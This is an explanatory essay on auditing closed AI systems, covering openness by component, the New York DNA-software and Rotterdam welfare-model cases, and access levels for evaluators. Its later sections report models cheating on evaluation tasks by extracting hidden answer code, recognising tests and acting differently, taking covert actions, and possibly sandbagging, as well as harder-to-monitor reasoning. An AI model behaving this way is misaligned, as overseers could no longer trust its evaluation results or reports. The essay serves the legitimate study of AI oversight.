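# Opening closed AI systems and making proprietary models auditable

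## What is closed in a closed AI system, and what an audit is

The companies with the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell access to their models without giving customers a copy. A customer types a question into a chat window or sends it from a program through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers run the model and send back an answer. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, classifies a model as open or closed by whether anyone can download its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that turn its inputs into outputs. Open models in this sense are more precisely called open-weight. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and how much they may alter it.

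Outsiders then have little more than the developer's word that it tested a model for dangerous abilities or kept medical records out of the training data. One remedy is to publish the system, and another is to keep it private but give chosen inspectors access. Either way, someone has to decide which of the system's many parts to publish or inspect.

### The parts of a system

An inspector might ask for any of these:

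- Source code: the training code that turns data into weights, and the inference code that runs the finished model. From it an inspector learns how the developer built the model and, with enough money, could repeat the procedure.
- Weights. With these an inspector can run the model in private, look at its inner calculations and retrain it.
- Training data: the text, images and other material the model learned from. Here an inspector can look for copyrighted, private or illegal content, and for the origin of a bias.
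- Documentation: the developer's account of design, testing and known limits, from published "model cards" to internal reports. It is the best evidence of what the developer knew.
- Usage logs: records of what users asked, what the system answered and what went wrong. An inspector needs them to see how the system behaves outside a test.
- Prompts and filters: the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to each user's message, and the software that screens questions and answers. With them an inspector can separate the model's own behaviour from the effect of its wrapping.

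An auditor who can examine only one part of an AI system can miss problems in another. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, instructing it not to avoid politically incorrect claims so long as it could substantiate them. Within days the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler", as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma recount in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026). An inspector who had only Grok's weights would not have found that instruction. Training data can also contain problems. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset, which they could examine because it was public. Even access to the training data gives only a partial view, since developers often use other models to filter and rank their data, and an outsider who cannot examine those models does not know what they removed.

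Nobel and colleagues divide the system into eight parts, because they also count the computing hardware, the application around the model and the people who build it. The hardware matters to inspectors too, because a very large set of weights is of little use without something to run it on.

### Openness, part by part

For ordinary software the question "is it open?" had a short answer, because nearly everything hung on the source code. Anyone can read, change and run the code of Linux; a buyer of Windows gets a program to run and nothing to read. Nobel and colleagues argue that lawmakers carried this habit of mind over to AI, where it misleads them, since a developer can open one part and keep the next one shut. Their earlier draft, *Unbundling AI Openness*, has the handier name for the result: the "AI openness matrix". The published article ends with such a matrix, a grid of ten models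 that the authors filled in from what developers had made public by February 2026. Newer models have since overtaken them, but the pattern is instructive. Three of the ten look like this:

| Part | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | private | private | partly open |
| Training code | private | private | open |
| Type of training hardware | private | disclosed | disclosed |
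| Inference code | private | open | open |
| Weights | private | open | open |
| Running logs and performance records | private | private | private |

Claude 4 is private in every row, though the grid has no row for system prompts, which Anthropic does publish. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases what people need to run and modify R1, but not its training data. Nvidia releases the most of any developer in the grid, and its model is the only one that comes with any of its training data or training code. The last row is private for all ten models. Developers of open-weight models also have no logs to publish from the copies that other people run.

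Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places releases on a six-step scale. At the first step, no one outside the developer can access the system. The second is staged release, as when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The third is hosted access through a web page or chat application, as with the image generator Midjourney. The fourth is access through an API, which lets researchers send queries in bulk and sometimes fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). The fifth is downloadable weights. The sixth is the fully open system, with every part available, as with the research collective EleutherAI's model GPT-J and the dataset behind it. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude models are at API access, DeepSeek's R1 is downloadable, and OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open.

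The scale is easier to use than the matrix but loses some information. Staged release is a timetable, and GPT-2's ended with the model downloadable. A model's place on the scale also doesn't determine who can use it. Solaiman treats that as a separate choice between public access and gated access, where the developer picks the users. Gating works fairly well for an API but badly for a download, because people pass files on. A developer may also lose control before it has finished deciding on access. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

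### The quarrel over "open source"

Calling a model open source improves its developer's reputation and, under some laws, exempts the developer from certain duties, so it matters who defines the term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has the strongest claim to do so. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the OSI requires the developer to supply the complete code for training and running the system, the weights and other parameters, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including data it cannot share, and explain where the data came from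 and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list which data are public or for sale, and where to get them.

Few commercial developers go that far. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, published slides in January of that year that list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as models that do not comply, and OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia among those that do. Mozilla's head of AI strategy, Ayah Bdeir, told The Decoder that the data requirement goes well beyond what most AI companies offer. Llama's licence also falls short. Under the terms for Llama 3.1, a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to get separate permission from Meta, and everyone else had to accept a list of forbidden uses. Critics call it open-washing when a company describes a model as open but withholds parts that the word implies.

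Other developers complain that the OSI asks too little because it requires a description of the data rather than the data itself. The defence published by All Things Open is largely legal. European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. Requiring the datasets themselves could therefore push developers to break the law or limit open models to smaller datasets, and it would rule out open models trained on medical records. The OSI's own statements are not quite consistent on this point. The definition requires descriptions and lists, whereas a separate explanation, also titled *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, includes "all legally shareable data" among the required components.

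Under this compromise, an inspector can be sure that a description of the data is good enough only by building an equivalent system from it, and hardly anyone could afford to do that for a large model. In practice, the inspector has a developer's statement about its data, which is much fuller than usual but still needs checking.

### What makes an inspection an audit

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a firm go through its books and report whether the accounts are accurate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes an audit in general as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, and gives fair-trade certification as another example. *AI auditing* (2024) defines it more narrowly as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Anyone reading an audit can therefore ask what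 the auditor checked, what standard they used, and who they were.

According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), an audit can examine a person, an organisation, a technical system or some combination, and the auditor may look at the code, the reasons behind a system's decisions or its effects on people. Each of these requires access to different parts of the system. A code audit needs the source code, for example, and an audit of effects is hard to do without usage logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model that is never sold can still do harm if it is stolen or used internally.

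An audit judges a system against a standard, while a test may only measure some property of it. Finding that a model answers one in fifty dangerous questions is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when the tester compares the result with, for example, a legal limit or the developer's claim that the model refuses all such questions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts the possible standards into ethical, legal and technical ones, and a single audit can use all three. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that deal with how AI systems fit together, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. However, more than 66% of the audits in that review were concepts or proposals, so the figure is better evidence about the research literature than about working auditors.

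The literature disagrees about who may audit. *AI auditing* accepts a company's own employees if they are separate enough from the team that built the system, and *Auditing of AI* also calls for operational independence from both internal and external auditors. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third parties. Their narrower usage fits closed models better, because the company's own claims are what is in doubt. Using third parties does not fully solve the problem, however, because the company commonly hires the external auditor and agrees the scope of the work by contract.

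### Publication and admission

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill and the hardware can audit the model without the developer's permission, and a second team can repeat the first team's work. CSET points out that the developer cannot close the model again once others have copies. Auditors can also examine only the parts that the developer releases, which never included the logs in the ten-model survey.

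Under admission, the developer lets particular people see private parts of the system under agreed conditions, and the public gets their conclusions. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel and colleagues call this "opaque with controlled access". Inspectors may see inputs and outputs alone (black-box access), some internal signals as well (grey-box), or the full workings of the model (white-box). Brundage and colleagues favour admission for the most capable closed models, arguing that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But the public has to trust the inspectors, and usually cannot read the terms on which they worked. Developers grant this access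 through one-off contracts, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the inspectors publish. Most outside assessments have no such access and rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

A developer can combine the two, for instance by publishing its system prompts and showing its logs to a few inspectors. As of December 2026, though, the strongest models' weights are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. The gap has been wider. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes a November 2024 report that put it at 5 to 22 months, and Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 average of about three months from the research group Epoch AI, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Brundage and colleagues count any general-purpose model within a year of the best as "frontier", so the leading open-weight models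 qualify, and outsiders can study them without permission. To look inside the strongest models, they need the developer's permission or a law that requires it to give them access.

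## Open is not the same as auditable

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's R1 freely but cannot check what text it was trained on. A closed system can also be auditable, just as accountants audit firms whose books the public never sees.

A system is auditable when a competent outsider can check a stated claim about it and report the result. The outsider needs a claim definite enough to check, enough access to check it, a way to confirm that the inspected system is the one people use, and freedom to publish the result. Publishing part of a system helps with access and usually with freedom to report, but it doesn't make a vague claim more definite, and it may leave outsiders unsure which system people use.

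### What an auditor needs

A test could refute a developer's claim that its model refuses at least 99% of the requests on a given list, but no test could refute the bare claim that the model is "safe". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject an assumption. If the assumption is that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, the burden of proof falls on whoever disputes it, and the threshold the auditor picks determines how often a fair tool will fail the audit by chance. After settling these points, the auditor can calculate how much evidence the audit needs.

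An audit's verdict is open to argument if nobody has settled the criteria for it. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify how to judge that, so two auditors could examine the same tool and disagree.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. Developers can get very different models from the same training data or the same training code, because other choices also shape the result. An auditor who has only the data or only the code therefore can't tell how the finished model behaves, and needs at least to be able to send it questions. To check what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice, the auditor needs documents, because the model's answers won't reveal either.

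Black-box results match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the same version that customers use, with the same prompts and filters around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also holds that this match is guaranteed, which is too strong because a developer can change the version, prompts or filters the day after an audit. Cryptographic proofs could show that the inspected model is the deployed one, but without them the auditor has to trust the developer or compare the two systems' answers. The auditor must also be free to report what they find, which a contract with the developer may restrict.

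### Four hard cases

Anyone can test a claim about the behaviour of a model with public weights and secret training data, such as R1. They can check, for instance, whether it answers medical questions as well in French as in English. They can also disprove a claim that the training data contained no patient records by getting the model to recite a real one, but failing to do so doesn't show that the claim is true. Developers often publish a single "knowledge cutoff", the date of their most recent training data, although a model's knowledge may be less up to date on some subjects than on others. Testers can discover these differences by asking the model questions, but they need the data to explain them.

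When a developer publishes code but no weights or data, readers can find decisions that people made, but not the effects of those decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. An outsider with the code could have spotted that ratio and asked the company to justify it. But they could not have learned from the ratio alone that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook's data scientists discovered this only in 2019, by studying the posts, and the public did not hear of it until 2021, from a whistleblower.

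A hosted service can differ from the model that its developer released. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and also runs the model in its own app, behind a filter. An auditor who downloads the weights finds that the model will explain how to make a poison, but a customer who asks the app the same question gets a refusal. Both results are correct, but they concern different systems. The service can also be more harmful than the weights alone. An audit of Grok's weights, for example, would have missed the abuse that xAI's instructions produced. Other companies may host the same weights with their own prompts or after further training, and an audit of the original doesn't cover those versions. Local Law 144 has a similar gap, because its rules don't specify whether the audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An audit report is much more useful if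 it names the model version, the prompt, the filters and the date.

A private model can meet every condition if inspectors see enough of it, confirm that it is the deployed version and are allowed to publish their conclusions. Permission to publish matters a lot. In 2016, defence experts in New York were allowed to read the entire source code of a DNA program that had been helping to convict people for five years, but a court order forbade them to discuss it.

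### New York's DNA software

The program was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's crime lab used it from April 2011 until the end of 2016 to interpret mixtures of DNA from two or three people. It produced a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | Hp) / P(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA evidence, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that an unknown person did. A ratio above 1 supports Hp, and a ratio below 1 supports Hd. ProPublica reported in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* that the lab estimated it had used FST in about 1,350 cases. When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the lab refused, saying it was proprietary.

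Federal judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order the lab to hand over the code. The defendant, Kevin Johnson, faced a gun charge, and FST had given ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for another. Johnson's experts found a function in the code that could discard evidence helpful to the defence and that the lab had not described in its publications or testimony. Caproni's protective order kept the details from the public until October 2017, when she lifted it at ProPublica's request. The lab did not oppose the request, though it continued to defend the program. ProPublica then posted the code online.

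FST examined DNA at 15 standard positions, or loci, calculated a ratio for each and multiplied the ratios together. People carry different variants, called alleles, at each locus, and the program stored how common each allele was in four population groups. The hidden function added up the frequencies of the alleles found in the evidence at a locus. If the total reached 0.97 in any of the four groups, the program ignored that locus, as Buckleton and Curran explained in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (2020). Ignoring a locus is equivalent to setting its ratio to 1, which can help or hurt the suspect. With invented ratios of 10, 5 and 0.01 at three loci, the product is 0.5, which favors the suspect. Without the third locus, the product is 50, which the lab would have called "moderate" support for the prosecution. The program gave users no notice when it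 dropped a locus.

The lab had added the function in a hurry. According to testimony that Judge Danny Chun summarised in *People v Burrus* (2023), FST produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible, a day after it went into use. A programmer had accidentally deleted a few words of code. The lab restored them, added the 0.97 rule to prevent further negative ratios and re-ran some of its earlier tests. It did not tell the state commission that had approved FST, because it believed the change did not affect the method. Courts were therefore hearing results from a version of the program that the state had not approved.

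Once the code was public, researchers could measure how much the function affected results. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran FST with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures with known contributors that the lab had made for its own validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of them. In 1,245 comparisons with true contributors, it changed the verbal label on the result (such as "moderate" or "strong" support) 36 times, and it caused FST to wrongly exclude three people whom it had correctly included without the function.

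The team then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it. In four of these 28,000 comparisons the function turned a correct exclusion into a false inclusion, and in five it did the reverse. There were 23 false inclusions with or without the function, so in these tests it did not make results worse for innocent people overall, but it did change which of them FST implicated. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* found no sign that the lab had meant to disadvantage the defence.

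A reply, *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool*, used a near-copy of FST to study three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a locus favoured the suspect when the evidence showed six alleles there and worked against the suspect when it showed five. Neither side was neutral, since two Legal Aid lawyers and one of Johnson's experts helped write the 2019 paper, and Buckleton and Curran testified for the prosecution in *Burrus*. But they were arguing over the effects of a specific rule, which no one outside the lab could have done before 2016.

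Opening the code also let researchers compare FST with other programs. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) ran the lab's mixtures through FST and two open-source programs, LRmix and EuroForMix. The average likelihood ratios differed significantly, even after the team matched the programs' settings as closely as it could. The comparison can't show which program was right, since experts generally hold that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against.

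The courts never agreed on FST. State judge Mark Dwyer excluded its results in 2015 and again in October 2017. He wrote in *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* (2019) that scientists' continuing inability to test the program was "a huge obstacle" to accepting it. Most of the state's trial judges disagreed with him. In March 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted FST, but found the error harmless. The court called having one lab as the program's sole developer and sole user "an invitation to bias", according to New York Appellate Digest's *A Frye Hearing Should Have Been Held* (2020). A New Jersey appeals court later rejected FST.

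In *Burrus*, a murder case from 1980, Chun heard from eight expert witnesses, including two who had studied the code for the defence. Chun admitted the FST evidence but ruled that the defence could raise the 0.97 rule before the jury. Publication thus gave defence lawyers a specific point on which to cross-examine, even though the court still allowed FST.

The lab did not tell past defendants whether the function had affected them. In *Legal Aid Lauds Ruling Against Flawed DNA Software Forensic Statistical Tool*, the Legal Aid Society called for a review of all 1,300 or so cases. The lab also did not release the code from before the change. Matthews and colleagues had to imitate the earlier version by disabling the function, and couldn't confirm that it matched exactly.

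### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model took in 315 facts about a person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each applying up to nine tests, and combined the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year on average.

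The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests for systems of this kind in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model. It first sent the source code, the list of variables and its own performance reports, then the model file after about a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. When the journalists looked at the code behind the charts, they found the real records, without names or phone numbers. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake.

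Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe two tests that they ran on each variable. They counted a person as high risk if the model's score was above the cut-off for the top 10% of the training data. For gender, one test asked whether women and men were equally likely to be high risk:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

A difference here might arise because the women in the data were younger, say, and not because of gender itself. So the team also made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored each person twice. The model passes this stricter test if, for any set of other characteristics c,

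P(high risk | woman, c) = P(high risk | man, c)

The team repeated its tests on synthetic records, in case the model behaved unusually on data it had already seen.

The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people short of money and people who spoke poor Dutch. Language can stand in for ethnicity, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high risk by language. In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The model's source code contained a script to check whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

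The journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men. To do that, they needed to know which of the people it flagged had committed fraud, but the city withheld those records on privacy grounds. The training data also covered only people the city had already investigated, so it didn't represent welfare recipients as a whole.

Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to a WIRED story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. The journalists' investigation, published in March 2023, added public detail on who scored highly and why. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that this was six years after the city began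 using the model.

### X's recommendation code

X, formerly Twitter, published code for its recommendation system in 2023 and again in 2026, without a court order. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the 2023 release as a model "skeleton", which showed the system's design and how its parts connected but left out the trained weights. Readers learned, for instance, that the system drew half the posts for each user from accounts they followed and half from accounts they didn't.

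Code published without the trained weights can help outsiders catch obvious flaws, or a company's false statement about how its system fits together. It can't settle the questions people most want to ask about a social network, such as whether it favours one political party, because two systems with the same code and different weights could rank the same posts in opposite orders. To test for favouritism, an auditor would need the trained model, realistic users and posts to run through it, and some assurance that X was running the same version. Republishing the code gives outsiders a more recent design to read, but doesn't supply any of these.

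### Which parts made the difference

Careful reading of the source code was enough to reveal two unannounced decisions, the 0.97 rule in New York and the unused bias check in Rotterdam. To learn what a system did to people, researchers had to run it on suitable cases, which they could do in New York and Rotterdam but not with X's skeleton code. The New York and Rotterdam programs were also small enough for outsiders to run on ordinary computers, unlike the largest language models.

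Neither official release included the data. New York's lab never published its validation samples, but it had handed them over on paper in 2012 after a separate court fight, and the defence team scanned and partly transcribed them. Rotterdam gave the journalists its records by accident. If the two authorities had released only what they meant to, Matthews and colleagues would have had a suspicious function but no ready way to measure its effect, and the Lighthouse team would have had to test the model on invented people.

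## Levels of access an auditor can be given

The researchers who studied New York's DNA software and Rotterdam's fraud model could run complete copies of them. Auditors of closed AI models usually can't, and have to work with whatever access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts that access into black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box.

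An invented example shows what each kind of access is good for. A developer claims that its new model can't break into a company's computer network without human help, and an auditor builds 300 practice networks to check. The claim is hard to confirm because the auditor has to show that the model lacks an ability. One successful break-in refutes the claim, but a failed attempt may only mean that the auditor didn't bring the ability out.

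### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough to run standard test sets, try to trick the model by hand, or search automatically for inputs that make it fail. The auditor can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one.

Suppose the model fails on all 300 networks. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, but only on networks like these, attacked with the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

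A model's score can depend heavily on its budget of tokens, the chunks of text that it reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work.

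The model may also fail because it refuses to attack anything, or because a filter stops it. To rule this out, a developer can switch off the filters and give the auditor a "helpful-only" version, which also answers harmful requests. The developer can also reveal the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. If the reasoning contains a serious attempt that goes wrong, a lack of ability is the more likely explanation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access, since the auditor still can't see the model's internal calculations.

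Black-box tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the strongest models, had this problem when it estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, even though it could read the model's chain of thought. White-box access might not have fixed this, because the problem was with the tasks and how to score them.

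### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor can use these probabilities to guide an attack by keeping the input changes that make a harmful answer more likely. They also give steadier estimates from fewer runs.

Suppose that breaking into a network depends on one particular command, which the model writes once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who makes 300 attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing it. An auditor with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the 1-in-10,000 chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the command's tokens. Such a rare ability is worth finding because an attacker who automates 100,000 attempts should expect about ten successes.

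The method works only if the auditor knows which command to look for, and a capable model might find another way in. The auditor also can't tell from a low probability whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned not to use it.

### White-box access

An auditor with white-box access can examine the weights and the activations, the values the model computes as it processes an input. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Gradients can guide the search for inputs that make the model fail, whereas a black-box tester must rely more on trial and error. White-box access also lets the auditor change the activations directly, look for particular concepts in them, or fine-tune the model.

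Fine-tuning is probably the most useful of these for testing the claim about networks. The auditor trains the model on a few dozen successful break-ins and then tests it on new networks. If its success rate jumps from zero to 30%, the model probably already had the ability and safety training had hidden it. The examples might have taught it something new, but this is less likely with so few. If the success rate stays at zero, the auditor has much stronger evidence for the claim than the 300 failures alone provided, although a better set of examples might still have worked.

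Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box method. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and as white-box only if the auditor also sets the training objective. Because the labels are ambiguous, an audit report should list what the auditor could do. A developer can also give white-box access without handing over the model, by letting auditors run their analyses on its servers but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

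### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers information about the model and how the developer built it, including training data, code, documents and internal test results. It complements the other kinds of access, because auditors still need access to the model itself to run tests on it.

In the example, the auditor might learn that the developer removed hacking manuals from the training data, which would support the claim a little, or find an internal report in which the model, on a larger budget, broke into two networks, which would refute it. Documents can also save the auditor time, because fine-tuning a large model needs carefully chosen settings, and the developer may have already spent weeks finding them.

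The documents may be incomplete or wrong, and even accurate ones don't establish how the finished model behaves. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), but METR was still relying on OpenAI's word that the answers were true.

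### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors send a model inputs and see its outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Their tests can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. Testers also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or its filters, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answer.

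Casper and colleagues also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box work. Researchers developed the attacks using the gradients of open models, then found that they also worked on the closed ones. An auditor with only black-box access therefore has to use attacks developed on other models or rely on slower methods.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what white-box access adds. An auditor may want to know whether a model changes its answers to suit conservatives or liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare example answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier on the model's activations to detect which side the user has claimed to be on. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger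 evidence than matching answers, but a better classifier might have succeeded, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It reasons that only the trained model can show how a system behaves, and that black-box access is the least intrusive way to test one. Developers reveal little about their trade secrets. Auditors can try situations that haven't happened yet, and can reuse the same test when a developer changes the model's design. The tests are also easy to repeat. Auditing a firm's human recruiters this way would mean giving them all a pile of applications to review, and they could behave better than usual because they knew about the audit. The paper holds that an AI system can't change its behavior for an audit in this way.

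The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box access is often insufficient and that auditors may need output probabilities or other information. It mainly objects to demanding full access every time, because audits tailored to each system would be hard to do on a large scale. For a hiring tool that scores applications, black-box tests on enough realistic cases can answer most questions about bias. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when a developer claims that a general-purpose model can't do something dangerous, because the main evidence for that claim is that tests failed to find the ability.

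### Models that recognise tests

The comparison with human recruiters has also become less convincing. Recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this makes outputs alone weaker evidence.

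Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of the model o3 and measure how often it took covert actions. When the researchers removed passages about whether o3 was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody could run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

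A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of test recognition 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that test recognition is always present and materially affects black-box results. Its figures don't fully support this, since 6.5% is a small share and the o3 experiment covered only one model, which newer models have since surpassed. Apollo is also one of the evaluators that would receive the access it asks for. But its argument doesn't depend on the effect always being large, because an evaluator who can't examine the activations has no good way to measure the effect in a given model.

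Test recognition matters for the claim about networks if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still got full marks on both sets of questions, but its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of test recognition in 52% of these samples, against 0% in comparison samples without the threat. OpenAI's playbook calls the scores reassuring but warns against reading too much into them. A model that recognised a test of its honesty would have had a reason to answer honestly. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo found test recognition in 41.1% of samples from the newer GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

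Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. The system card calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading this reasoning. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could evidently catch it. METR may become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out "requires deep access to internal systems".

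Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's recognition that it is in a safety test, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same.

### Access, information and time

An auditor with full white-box access for one afternoon might learn less than one with black-box access for a month. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to study it, then combine the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

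Charnock and colleagues designed the levels around the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It mentions three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each, based on their own reading of the Code.

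| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with chain of thought, a helpful-only version and filters on or off | Adds output probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the auditor's own objective |
| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, data used to train safeguards |
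| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

A developer that offers little time or information can partly make up for it by giving the auditor deeper access to the model. For example, output probabilities let an auditor get precise results from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. Extra documents help less in that case, because the auditor won't have time to read them. Documents also can't always make up for limited access to the model. An auditor could read every document about a model without finding a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

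Giving evaluators more time can make their results less relevant. If an evaluation starts 20 business days before release, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results describe a version nobody will use. But evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and they tend to find only the obvious problems.

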